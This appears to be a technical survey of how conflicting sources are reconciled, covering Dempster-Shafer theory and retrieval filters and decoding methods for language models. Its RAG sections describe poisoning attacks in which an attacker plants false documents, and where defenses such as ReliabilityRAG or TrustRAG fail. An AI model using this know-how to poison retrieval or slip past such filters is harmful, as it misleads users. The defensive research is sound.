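Two sources can also disagree because they describe different things. *Repeated exposure to either consistently spatiotemporally congruent or consistently incongruent audiovisual stimuli* (2022) gives the example of someone searching for a runaway dog who sees one bush move and hears rustling from another. If the bushes are far apart, running to a point between them is a bad idea. The eyes and ears may both be accurate, with the dog in one bush and the wind in the other.

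Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model of how people handle this. It treats a flash and a sound as coming either from one cause ($C=1$) or from two ($C=2$). Given the sensed positions $x_V$ and $x_A$ of the flash and the sound, the probability of a common cause is

$$p(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A) = \frac{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\, p_{\text{common}}}{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\, p_{\text{common}} + p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}2)\,(1-p_{\text{common}})}$$

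where $p_{\text{common}}$ is how often the observer expects a sight and a sound to belong together. The model then makes two estimates of where the sound came from. One is a precision-weighted average that uses the flash, and the other ignores the flash. The final estimate mixes the two:

$$\hat{s}_A = p(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{s}_{A,C=1} + p(C{=}2 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{s}_{A,C=2}$$

To test it, they presented 19 people with a brief flash, a burst of noise or both at once, at any of five positions spread over 20 degrees. The participants pressed buttons to report where each had come from. Vision was far more precise, with a standard deviation of 2.1 degrees compared with 9.2 for hearing. If people had always combined the signals, vision would have had about 95% of the weight, and the sound would have seemed to come from almost the same place as the flash. The flash had much less influence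 than that, and its influence declined the farther apart the two were. The model explained 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always combines the signals.

The fitted value of $p_{\text{common}}$ was only 0.28. With the average fitted values, the formula gives a 39% chance of a common cause when the flash and sound both seem to come from straight ahead, and about 8% when they seem to be 20 degrees apart, 10 on each side of straight ahead. A model that always kept the signals separate fitted the responses worse than the causal model, and one that always combined them fitted much worse than either. Körding and colleagues also found a worse fit when the causal model chose the most probable position instead of minimizing squared error. On this task, people seem to give a doubtful signal less weight instead of dropping it. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal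 Recalibration* (2026) reviews many later experiments in which people and other primates moved just as gradually from combining signals to separating them.

Dropping a source because it is far from another can bias the one that is kept. In an earlier experiment, participants pointed to where they heard a sound and also said whether they thought it had the same cause as a flash. When they said the causes were different, they placed the sound slightly farther from the flash than it really was. Körding and colleagues explain this as a selection effect. If the flash is 5 degrees to the right of the sound, people are most likely to report two causes on trials where noise in their hearing shifts the perceived sound to the left. Similarly, if a designer drops one of two thermometers when their readings conflict, but both actually work, the reading that is kept will tend to be wrong in the direction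 away from the one that was dropped.

Under the model, suppressing a source can also make sense when neither source is faulty. After a wrong-patient error, for instance, the system should ignore the mismatched report when interpreting the X-ray, but keep the report as evidence about the patient it describes.

### Zadeh's example

Reconciling sources by formula can produce an answer that both of them consider very unlikely. The best-known case involves Dempster–Shafer theory, which engineers use to combine sensors and medical evidence. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. It lets a source spread its belief, called mass, over sets of possibilities as well as single ones, so a doctor can assign 0.3 to "meningitis or concussion" without dividing that amount between the two. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses for every pair of claims,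 throws away the pairs that cannot both be true, and scales up what is left so that it adds to 1:

$$m(X) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa} \sum_{Y \cap Z = X} m_1(Y)\, m_2(Z)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two sources' masses, and $\kappa$ is the total mass the rule discards. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh applied the rule to two doctors who examine the same patient. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for the theory, gives a version in which one doctor assigns meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. The other assigns concussion 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01.

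| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumor (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis (0.99)** | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
| **Tumor (0.01)** | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001, tumor |

The contradictory pairs of diagnoses have a combined probability of 0.9999. The rule discards them and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which gives the tumor a probability of 1. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, points out that the result is the same however small the probability both doctors give the tumor. If each had given it one chance in a billion, the rule would still give it a probability of 1.

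Zadeh objected more broadly to the rescaling. In a 1984 review of Shafer's book in *AI Magazine*, he imagined a defense minister who asks experts where a foreign submarine is hiding. Some reply that there is no submarine. In his simplified account, rescaling amounts to not counting those experts. If four of ten experts deny that there is a submarine and three of the other six are sure it is in a particular bay, leaving out the four raises the average certainty that it is there from 30% to 50%. Zadeh complained that this "suppresses an important aspect of the experts opinion".

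Defenders of the rule reply that the strange answer comes from what the doctors claimed. The first doctor gave concussion zero probability, which means it is impossible, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right about that, a tumor is the only diagnosis left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the three diseases were equally likely to begin with. But real doctors seldom mean that a disease is impossible, and if the first doctor moves just 0.01 from meningitis to concussion, the combined answer becomes 99% concussion and 1% tumor. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, had already observed that a zero and a very small value can lead to very different results. This explains the strange answer, but it also means that a trivial change in one source's report can reverse the diagnosis.

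In 2005 Rolf Haenni argued that Zadeh had modelled the situation wrongly. *Zadeh Example* builds on this by assuming that at least one doctor is right, instead of requiring both to be. The same rule then puts 98% of the belief on "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumor a plausibility, or upper limit on its probability, of about 2%. *DSmT*, another paper on the rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original open. That's true, but the modification is reasonable, since two doctors who contradict each other this strongly can't both be reliable.

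Shafer's own remedy was to discount each source before combining it, to allow for the chance that it is unreliable. If each doctor has a 5% chance of being unreliable, and an unreliable diagnosis carries no information, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 48% each and the tumor about 1%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that analysts shouldn't use discounting as an ad hoc repair after getting a bad result. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a designer who sets the discount beforehand from the doctors' records.

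Other theorists changed Dempster's rule so that the conflict stays visible. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of the changed rules on a version of the example in which each doctor gives 0.9 to a favored diagnosis and 0.1 to the shared one. Dempster's rule again returns certainty in the shared diagnosis. Philippe Smets's rule leaves 0.99 on the conflict. Ronald Yager's moves that 0.99 to "any of the three diseases", and Dubois and Prade's puts 0.81 on "one of the two diseases that the doctors favored". None of these three rules picks a treatment, but an overseer could see from any of their results that the doctors disagree. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) says that Dempster's rescaling hides the conflict and suits only sources that are independent, reliable and not in serious disagreement.

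Zadeh came to favor not combining some sources. In a paper from the mid-1980s, *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu proposed combining two sources only if a single table of cases could produce both sets of numbers without a contradiction in any row. The two doctors' numbers fail this test. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a direct reply, argues that the obstacle disappears if each doctor's numbers describe what is probable given that doctor's evidence, instead of how often each disease occurs.

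Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the dispute by building an electronic circuit, the "Z-box", to combine two equally reliable sources with Zadeh's numbers. They say its output clearly invalidates Dempster's answer. But a circuit can only show what follows from the assumptions built into it, and the dispute is about which assumptions suit the doctors. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) take a more useful approach in *Every pooling rule has its world*. For each common rule, they work out what the sources must be like for the rule to give the correct probability, then simulate such sources to check. Averaging two probabilities is correct when each describes a different case and only one of the cases applies. Multiplying their odds is correct when both sources are well calibrated, start from the same prior and have independent evidence.

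### Knowing which source to drop

When the two thermometers disagree, their readings show that something is wrong but not which one has failed. The split of 83% to 16% comes from the ratio of 4.95% to 0.95%, which the designer supplied before either reading arrived. If the designer had mixed up the two fault rates, the same calculation would drop the working thermometer in 83% of such conflicts. If both fail 5% of the time, each has a 49% chance of being the only faulty one, so the designer needs outside information to choose between them, such as a maintenance record or the temperature a minute earlier. Someone who builds a system to read documents rarely has even a rough fault rate for each source.

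A third thermometer can help, because the designer can believe the two that agree. If three yes-or-no alarms are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on one alarm. To be certain of outvoting $k$ faulty sources, a designer needs at least $2k+1$ in total. Faulty thermometers that show random numbers are less dangerous than faulty alarms, because two of them will seldom agree, so two failures usually leave no majority.

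These figures depend on the sources failing independently. Suppose that 1% of the time a single cause, such as a power fault, makes all three alarms wrong together. The majority's error rate then rises from 0.7% to 1.7%, and adding more alarms on the same supply can't bring it below 1%. Shared evidence causes a similar problem. If two doctors start from even odds and independently give pneumonia a probability of 0.8, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.94. If the second doctor only read the first one's notes, the probability should stay at 0.8. Tammet and colleagues find that a different rule, geometric pooling, is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence, but the designer has to know that they do.

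The numbers alone can't show whether sources are independent. Critics complained that Dempster's rule requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" without defining them, whereas probability theory formally defines independence. Shafer, in *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, replies that users of Bayesian methods must make the same judgment themselves: "The machinery does not tell us whether to make the judgement." A wrong judgment does the most damage when sources fail together and agree, as can happen with web pages that copied the same mistake or aircraft sensors that froze in the same position. Two such sources will outvote a third, and the system will drop the only one that was right.

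## Removing conflicting documents before the model reads them

A system that searches the web rarely has fault rates for the pages it finds, so designers often judge each page by whether the other pages agree with it. A filter uses that judgment to select which retrieved documents the model receives. Fetching more documents is a poor substitute for filtering. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) found in *ReFilter* that each extra document made the set more likely to contain the right evidence, but accuracy rose at first and then fell because the extra documents also brought in irrelevant and conflicting material.

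*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, an early defense against false documents. The method splits the documents into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers, for example by collecting the most frequent keywords. A few false documents can therefore spoil only a few of the answers. However, a handful of keywords can't convey much of a long answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) kept the separate answers but used them only to choose documents.

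### How ReliabilityRAG chooses documents

The system works through these steps:

1. The search engine returns a ranked list, typically of ten documents, and the model answers the question from each document alone. The system discards any document for which the model replies "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. It performs natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A pair counts as contradictory if the model gives contradiction a probability of at least 0.5.
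3. The system builds a graph with one point for each document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.
5. If several sets tie for largest, it picks the one whose documents rank higher in the search results.
6. The model answers the question again, this time from the full text of the chosen documents.

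Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets and 20 have about a million, so a computer can check all of them in milliseconds. Most of the extra time is spent generating the separate answers. With Mistral-7B, a small model, the whole process took a median of 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 without the filter.

Shen and colleagues give an example with five documents, two of which an attacker controls. The graph has two largest sets, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, and the system chooses {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5. A made-up question about when a bridge opened shows how such a tie can arise:

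| Search rank | Answer from that document alone | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the 1930s | 4 |
| 2 | Before the Second World War | 4 |
| 3 | 1936 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 1952 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 1938 | 3, 4 |

Documents 1 and 2 are compatible with either 1936 or 1938, so only search rank determines whether the filter keeps document 3 or document 5. If the attacker controls documents 4 and 5, the filter removes both. If the false date had ranked third and the true one fifth, the same rule would have kept the false one. The contradiction test is correct in both cases, because a vague answer is compatible with more than one precise answer. The model that writes the final answer gets no information about the discarded documents, so it can't mention them.

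### What the guarantee assumes

If the contradiction test is perfect, the filter removes every false document as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the list, which is the usual limit for a majority vote. The honest documents all agree with one another, so they form a set without contradictions that contains more than half of the list. A false document contradicts every honest one, so any set without contradictions that includes it can contain only false documents and must be smaller.

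Real tests make mistakes, so the paper's main theorem has stricter conditions. The attacker may control at most a fifth of the documents. If $m$ is the number of honest documents, $\epsilon_1$ the chance that the test wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them, and $\epsilon_2$ the chance that it misses one between an honest document and a false one, the theorem requires

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

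where $e$ is about 2.718, $\mu$ is a constant below one half and $\delta$ a constant between 0 and 1. The chance that a false document ends up in the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the list gets longer. With eight honest documents out of ten and $\mu$ set to 0.25, the test may wrongly flag about 3% of honest pairs and miss up to about 23% of the real contradictions. With 16 honest documents out of 20, the limit on false alarms halves to about 1.6%.

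The test Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures don't separate false alarms from missed contradictions, so they don't establish that the theorem's conditions hold. The proof also assumes that the test's errors are independent across pairs, which is doubtful. If the test misses the contradiction between a false page and one honest page, it will probably also miss the contradiction between that false page and another honest page with similar wording.

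The theorem applies only when the list is long enough, and it doesn't cover the five-document example because two-fifths of those documents are false. To study short lists, Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The chance of keeping a false document stayed near zero until the attacker controlled about three of 10 documents, or about seven of 20.

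### Accuracy with and without an attack

Shen and colleagues then measured how often models answered correctly when an attacker controlled one of ten documents. These are the percentages for 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with GPT-4o as the grader:

| Model and method | No attack | Attacker controls the top document | Attacker controls the bottom document |
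|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no filter | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, no filter | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |

The filter barely lowers GPT-4o-mini's performance when there is no attack and prevents most of the damage when there is one. ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG is larger for long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies and the bottom document was false, the biographies scored 9.8 out of 100 for quality with no filter, 61.4 with RobustRAG and 79 with ReliabilityRAG.

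It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from detecting contradictions. In a further experiment with Mistral-7B on questions about the news, Shen and colleagues randomly reversed the filter's verdicts on pairs of answers. With half of the verdicts reversed, which made them no better than a coin toss, accuracy was still 55% when the top document was false and 51% when the bottom one was. Without the filter, it was 49% and 12%. They take this as evidence that the method degrades gracefully. But since random verdicts still did much better than no filter when the bottom document was false, part of the benefit must come from passing on fewer documents and favoring the ones that rank highly.

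Most of the ten documents also lack the correct answer. On average, only 31% contained it for questions from Natural Questions, and only 26% for questions about the news. An attacker who controls four of the ten could therefore outnumber the honest documents that contain the answer. To study attacks on several documents at once, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant documents with reworded copies of relevant ones. When four of the ten documents in these cleaned lists were false, Mistral-7B answered about 52% of the news questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. Accuracy in practice could be lower, because ordinary search results would seldom contain so many honest pages that agree.

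For short answers, using the graph can be equivalent to taking a plurality vote. If the test only checks whether two answers match, the largest set of documents without contradictions is the largest group with the same answer. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compared ReliabilityRAG with a plurality vote under these conditions, and the two gave identical predictions on every question.

### Consulting the model's memory

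A majority vote among the documents fails once most of them are false, so TrustRAG also uses the model's parametric memory. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) noticed that documents an attacker adds for the same question tend to resemble one another more than legitimate documents do. TrustRAG therefore sorts the documents into two clusters by similarity of meaning and removes a cluster that is suspiciously uniform. The model then writes out relevant information from its parametric memory, compares this with the remaining documents, discards material that conflicts or is irrelevant, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

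With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, RobustRAG's accuracy was 61% when none of the documents were false, 51% when a fifth were, 23% when three-fifths were, and 11% when all were. TrustRAG's accuracy stayed between 82% and 85% throughout.

But if every document is false, correct answers have to come almost entirely from the model's memory. The same model answered 70% of these questions correctly without any documents, so it didn't badly need retrieval for this test. People mostly add retrieval for questions that the model can't answer from memory or would answer with outdated information. Tan, Zheng and colleagues write in *PRA-RAG* that existing defenses are unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved content. Shen and colleagues also object to the clustering step, because an attacker can write false documents that resemble honest ones.

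*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a filter that maps which claims in the documents support or contradict one another. If the claims contradict one another too much, or come from too narrow a range of websites, the filter blocks all of the documents and tells the model to answer from memory. The filter blocks nearly every set that consists only of false documents. It seems poorly suited to breaking news, where early reports often contradict one another and the model's memory contains nothing about the event.

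### Measuring the conflict instead of removing it

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) keeps the conflicting passages and calculates how strongly they conflict. It uses a modified version of Dempster's rule, a formula that can combine two doctors' conflicting diagnoses into certainty that the patient has a brain tumor. A small model scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. If there are two candidates and a passage scores 8 for the first and 0 for the second, the system assigns a mass of 0.8 to the first and leaves 0.2 undecided.

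Suppose two such passages support opposite answers. The mass on contradictory pairs is $K = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the mass on both being undecided is $h = 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Dempster's rule would discard the 0.64 and rescale what is left, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.11. EvidentialRAG transfers a share $\lambda$ of the conflict to the uncertainty instead:

$$U = h + \lambda K$$

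With the default $\lambda$ of 0.6, $U$ is 0.42. The system answers directly if $U$ is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if $U$ is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if $U$ is above 0.65. It would therefore report that the two passages disagree, whereas with Dempster's rule it would have answered directly.

The test questions came from CRAG, a retrieval benchmark, and had ambiguous or unreliable evidence. EvidentialRAG made unsupported or contradicted claims in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier system that checks the quality of what it retrieves, and 68.4% with no safeguard. It properly described the conflict in 51.2% of cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG, but an improvement was expected because this second measure tracks the behavior that EvidentialRAG adds. A more informative comparison replaced only the formula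 with the ordinary version of Dempster's rule, which raised unsupported claims to 45.6% and lowered the share of cases where the system described the conflict to 31.2%. On ordinary questions, EvidentialRAG was almost as accurate as Corrective RAG, with 53.8% exact-match accuracy against 54.1%, but it declined to commit to an answer on 39.2% of the ambiguous ones.

The formula can hide minority views because it combines passages one at a time and the result depends on their order, which is a flaw. Suppose five passages have the scores above, four for one answer and one for the other. If the dissenting passage comes last, $U$ is 0.48 and the system reports the disagreement. If it comes first, $U$ rises to 0.42 after the second passage, then falls with each of the remaining three to about 0.02, and the system gives the majority's answer without comment. If the system combines passages in order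 of search rank, it would report a lone dissent from the worst-ranked page and ignore one from the best-ranked page. EvidentialRAG also treats every passage as equally reliable, which Hossain and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Questions with several right answers

Removing conflicting documents assumes that accurate documents agree, but they can give different answers when a question is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to test systems on such questions. It has 500 questions, each containing a name shared by several people or things, with an average of 2.20 valid answers per question. One to three documents support each valid answer. Each question also comes with up to two false documents, in which a wrong name or number replaces the right one, and up to two irrelevant ones. The average question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.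 A response is correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

Wang and colleagues didn't test ReliabilityRAG, but we can work out what it would do with their question about Michael Jordan's year of birth. Three documents each give a different year: 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor, and 1998, which is false. The system discards a fourth document because it has no date. If the test treats different years as contradictory, the largest consistent set contains a single document, and the system keeps whichever ranks highest. The user then gets only one of the two correct years, or possibly 1998. If a second page about the basketball player also gave 1963, the system would keep those two pages and discard the one about the professor.

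They did test Astute RAG, which sorts the documents and the model's own recollections into consistent groups and then judges which groups to trust, much as TrustRAG's later steps do. They also ran it and their own system, MADAM-RAG, on two existing datasets. FaithEval questions have one right answer and some false evidence, while AmbigDocs questions have several right answers. The percentages for GPT-4o-mini were:

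| Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG raised scores when the conflict came from false evidence but lowered them sharply when it came from an ambiguous question, even though its instructions told the model to select all well-supported answers. The pattern was the same but weaker in two larger models. With Llama-3.3-70B, for example, Astute RAG raised the FaithEval score from 27.3 to 37.1 and lowered the AmbigDocs score from 54.2 to 46.8.

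MADAM-RAG does better on both because it takes each document into account, even one that most of the others contradict. Each copy of the model starts from a single document and can revise its answer over up to three rounds, after reading a summary of the other copies' responses. A copy that has only the professor's biography can keep answering 1956. MADAM-RAG with Llama-3.3-70B had the best RAMDocs score of any method, but that score was 34.4%, only slightly above the 32.6% that the same model achieved with all the documents in one prompt.

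A model can also leave out a valid answer when no filter is used. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers and no false documents, gave one answer a single supporting document, and varied the number for the other from one to three. As the imbalance grew, Llama-3.3-70B's performance with all the documents in one prompt fell by up to 8%, apparently because it increasingly left out the answer with less support. A majority filter would always remove that answer. MADAM-RAG's performance fell less, but the step that combines the copies' answers makes it slightly more likely to miss a right one. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because including a false answer can do more harm than omitting a true one. This is reasonable when the question is about a year of birth, but less so when it is about which drugs a patient has to avoid.

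Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a consistent majority does not hold for ambiguous questions, and that the system would then follow the highest-ranked documents. They suggest that a later version could look for several large, highly ranked sets of documents, and either present each view or ask the user what they meant.

### When the minority is right

A correct answer can also be in the minority because it is new. On the morning after Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final, a search for the reigning champions might have returned nine older pages that named Argentina and one match report that named Spain. ReliabilityRAG would keep the nine older pages and remove the match report. None of the pages is malicious, and the older ones were correct when published. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that honest documents agree with one another.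 Ranking the match report first wouldn't change the result, because the system uses search rank only to break ties.

Rank matters more in the version that Shen and colleagues designed for longer lists. It repeatedly draws two documents at random, favoring those near the top, answers from each pair, and then looks for the largest consistent set of answers. In a test with 50 documents, one of them false, the false document was in the chosen set for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th, and under 1% when it ranked last. The method treats true and false documents alike, so a lone correct document would probably survive about as often. A correction's chance of surviving would then depend largely on how quickly the search engine moves it up the list.

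Other filters are more likely to remove dissenting documents. *RAGSentinel* (2026) measures how far each document is from the consensus and passes on only the closest ones, up to half of the list. If only one document corrects an error that the others share, it is likely to be among the first removed.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, designed a filter for questions that a system answers again and again as the web changes. It treats the previous answer as one more piece of evidence and updates its belief in that answer with Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is how well the answer fitted the documents last time and $L$ is how well it fits the new ones, the updated belief is

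$$S = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.9 for Argentina, and $L$ is also 0.9 because nine of the ten new pages still name Argentina. Then $S$ is 0.99, so the system's belief in Argentina rises on the day that answer becomes wrong. With the same $\pi$, $S$ falls to 0.5 only when $L$ is down to 0.1. The system also calculates how strongly the new documents contradict the old answer, so $S$ alone doesn't determine the outcome. The slow response to new evidence is partly intentional, because it stops one false page from overturning a well-supported answer. RADAR can follow a correction once most pages have adopted it, but it has no good way to recognize the first page that reports it.

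The ten pages alone can't show whether the one that disagrees is a correction or a fabrication, so a system needs evidence from outside them. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a filter that keeps several candidate answers and searches separately for evidence on each. A search for "Spain" and "2026 final" would find more match reports, while a search for a fabricated result should find less support unless the attacker has planted that too. When the system searched for evidence on only one candidate, its accuracy fell, and the loss grew with the number of false documents.

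Some fields have an official record to check documents against. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reviews existing defenses and notes that they weigh sources against one another, but none checks values against an authoritative table. A current list of tournament results would settle the question about Spain no matter how many older pages named Argentina, but many questions people type into a search engine have no such list.

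## Weakening one source inside the model

A filter can keep a document out of the prompt, but it can't filter out what the model learned in training. To suppress the model's memory, a designer has to change how the model computes an answer from the prompt. This requires access to the scores the model gives to possible next words, or to the numbers inside its layers. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, note that their method therefore won't work with commercial services that return only text, and most of the experiments have used fairly small open models. Related techniques can weaken one of two supplied documents, or the text that comes with an image, but the best-studied ones weaken memory.

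### Context-aware decoding

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which calculates the scores twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. The second set reflects what the model would write from memory. The system then combines them:

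$$\text{new score} = (1+\alpha)\, s_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{without}}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a larger one takes more of the memory away. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions on which the document and the memory conflict. Here is what happens with an $\alpha$ of 1 if the model is choosing between two words:

| | Document's answer | Remembered answer |
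|---|---|---|
| Score with the document | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Score without the document | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| New score | 2 × 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 3.0 = 0.0 |
| Probability before | 38% | 62% |
| Probability after | 95% | 5% |

With the document in the prompt, the model still prefers the remembered answer. But adding the document raises the score of the document's answer by 2 and lowers the score of the remembered answer by 1.5, and CAD amplifies those changes. Any $\alpha$ above one-seventh would reverse the preference in this example, so $\alpha = 1$ is a strong setting.

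With a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, CAD raised the share of answers that matched an altered document from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also reduced invented details in summaries. In a summary of a news article about an actor's death, ordinary decoding added an unsupported age of 82, while CAD used only details from the article. On one set of news articles, the same model's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The summary results give some support to the idea that a model invents less when one of its sources has less influence. The support is indirect because Shi and colleagues didn't choose the articles for contradicting the model's memory, and the invented details were stray facts rather than attempts to explain a conflict.

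### Adjusting the strength

CAD can hurt accuracy when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose the right answer scores 3 both with and without the document, and a stray phrase scores 1 with it and −3 without it. Ordinary decoding gives the right answer a probability of 88%. With an $\alpha$ of 1, the new scores are 3 for the right answer and 5 for the stray phrase, so the probability of the right answer falls to 12%. This happens because CAD favors whatever the document made more likely, and a document can add little to the score of an answer that the model already rated highly.

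In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B when the US hockey team won the Olympics and supplied a passage that mentioned the wins in 1960 and 1980. The model answered "1960" with ordinary decoding and "not provided" with CAD.

Later methods adjust $\alpha$ to the amount of conflict. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) recalculates it for every token from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. For the stray phrase, $\alpha$ would be about 0.05, and the right answer would keep a probability of 86%. In the earlier example, $\alpha$ would be 0.17, which raises the probability of the document's answer from 38% to only 53%.

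Their experiments show the same trade-off. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions where the document and the model's memory usually agree, Llama-3-8B answered 85.7% correctly with ordinary decoding, 40.2% with CAD and 82.5% with AdaCAD. On NQ-Swap, where every document contradicts the model's memory, the figures were 47.8%, 77.9% and 62.3%. AdaCAD avoided nearly all of CAD's loss on TriviaQA but gave up about half of its gain on NQ-Swap. *CoCoA* (2025) refines the adjustment by also using the model's confidence.

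Lee and colleagues noticed that deleting the passage for the second calculation also changes the instruction, since a prompt without a passage can't include an instruction to answer from one. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), separates the two changes by comparing the full prompt with two others. One contains a passage from a different question, and the other has an instruction to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Swapping the passage affected the model's output far more than reversing the instruction did. But the instruction mattered mostly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so FCD can amplify the instruction's effect with little harm to other answers.

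These are the average changes from ordinary decoding across six models, in percentage points:

| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| FCD | +7.2 | +0.8 |

FCD keeps most of CAD's benefit and avoids its loss of accuracy on ordinary passages, but it takes about three times as long as ordinary decoding because the model has to process three prompts.

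### Muting the layers that recall facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, weaken the memory before it reaches the scores. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward networks hold most of the facts a model has memorized. ParamMute looks for the ones most associated with answers that contradict a document, and turns them down:

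1. The model, Llama-3-8B, answers each question five times without a document. The researchers keep the questions on which at least three of the answers agree.
2. Two other models compare the usual answer with a document that contains the right one. They sort the answers into those that agree with the document and those that contradict it.
3. For each layer, the researchers measure what share of the feed-forward network's neurons are active in each group of answers. They select the eight layers where the contradictory answers show the largest excess.
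4. They multiply the activation in those layers by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
5. They retrain the model to rely on documents.

For a token represented by $x$, the altered network computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \left(\lambda \cdot \sigma(Kx)\right)^{\top} V$$

The product $Kx$ measures how well the token matches each of many stored patterns, $\sigma$ determines how active each match becomes, and $V$ holds what each pattern adds to the output. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0, as Huang and colleagues did, switches the network off.

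The retraining in the last step penalizes the model unless the right answer is much more probable with the document than without it. If $q$ is the question, $c$ the document and $y$ the right answer, part of the penalty is

$$\left[\gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\right]_+$$

where $\gamma$ is the required margin and the brackets turn negative values into zero. A model can reduce this penalty by reading documents better or by getting worse at answering without them. Both seem to have happened, because the retrained model found right answers extremely improbable when it had no document.

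On average, ParamMute raised the share of answers that matched the document by 6.17 percentage points on CoFaithfulQA, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues built, and by 54.63 points on an existing one called ConFiQA. (Another table in the paper has a higher starting score for ConFiQA, which would make the second gain about 47 points.)

Muting the layers accounts for less of ParamMute's improvement than the name suggests. On CoFaithfulQA, the unmodified model scored 63.4%, muting alone raised the score to 68.6%, and retraining raised it to 69.5% with or without muting. Adding muting to retraining slightly reduced the share of answers that matched the model's memory, from 7.0% to 6.2%. On ConFiQA, ParamMute averaged 69.8%, compared with 67.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on questions with documents.

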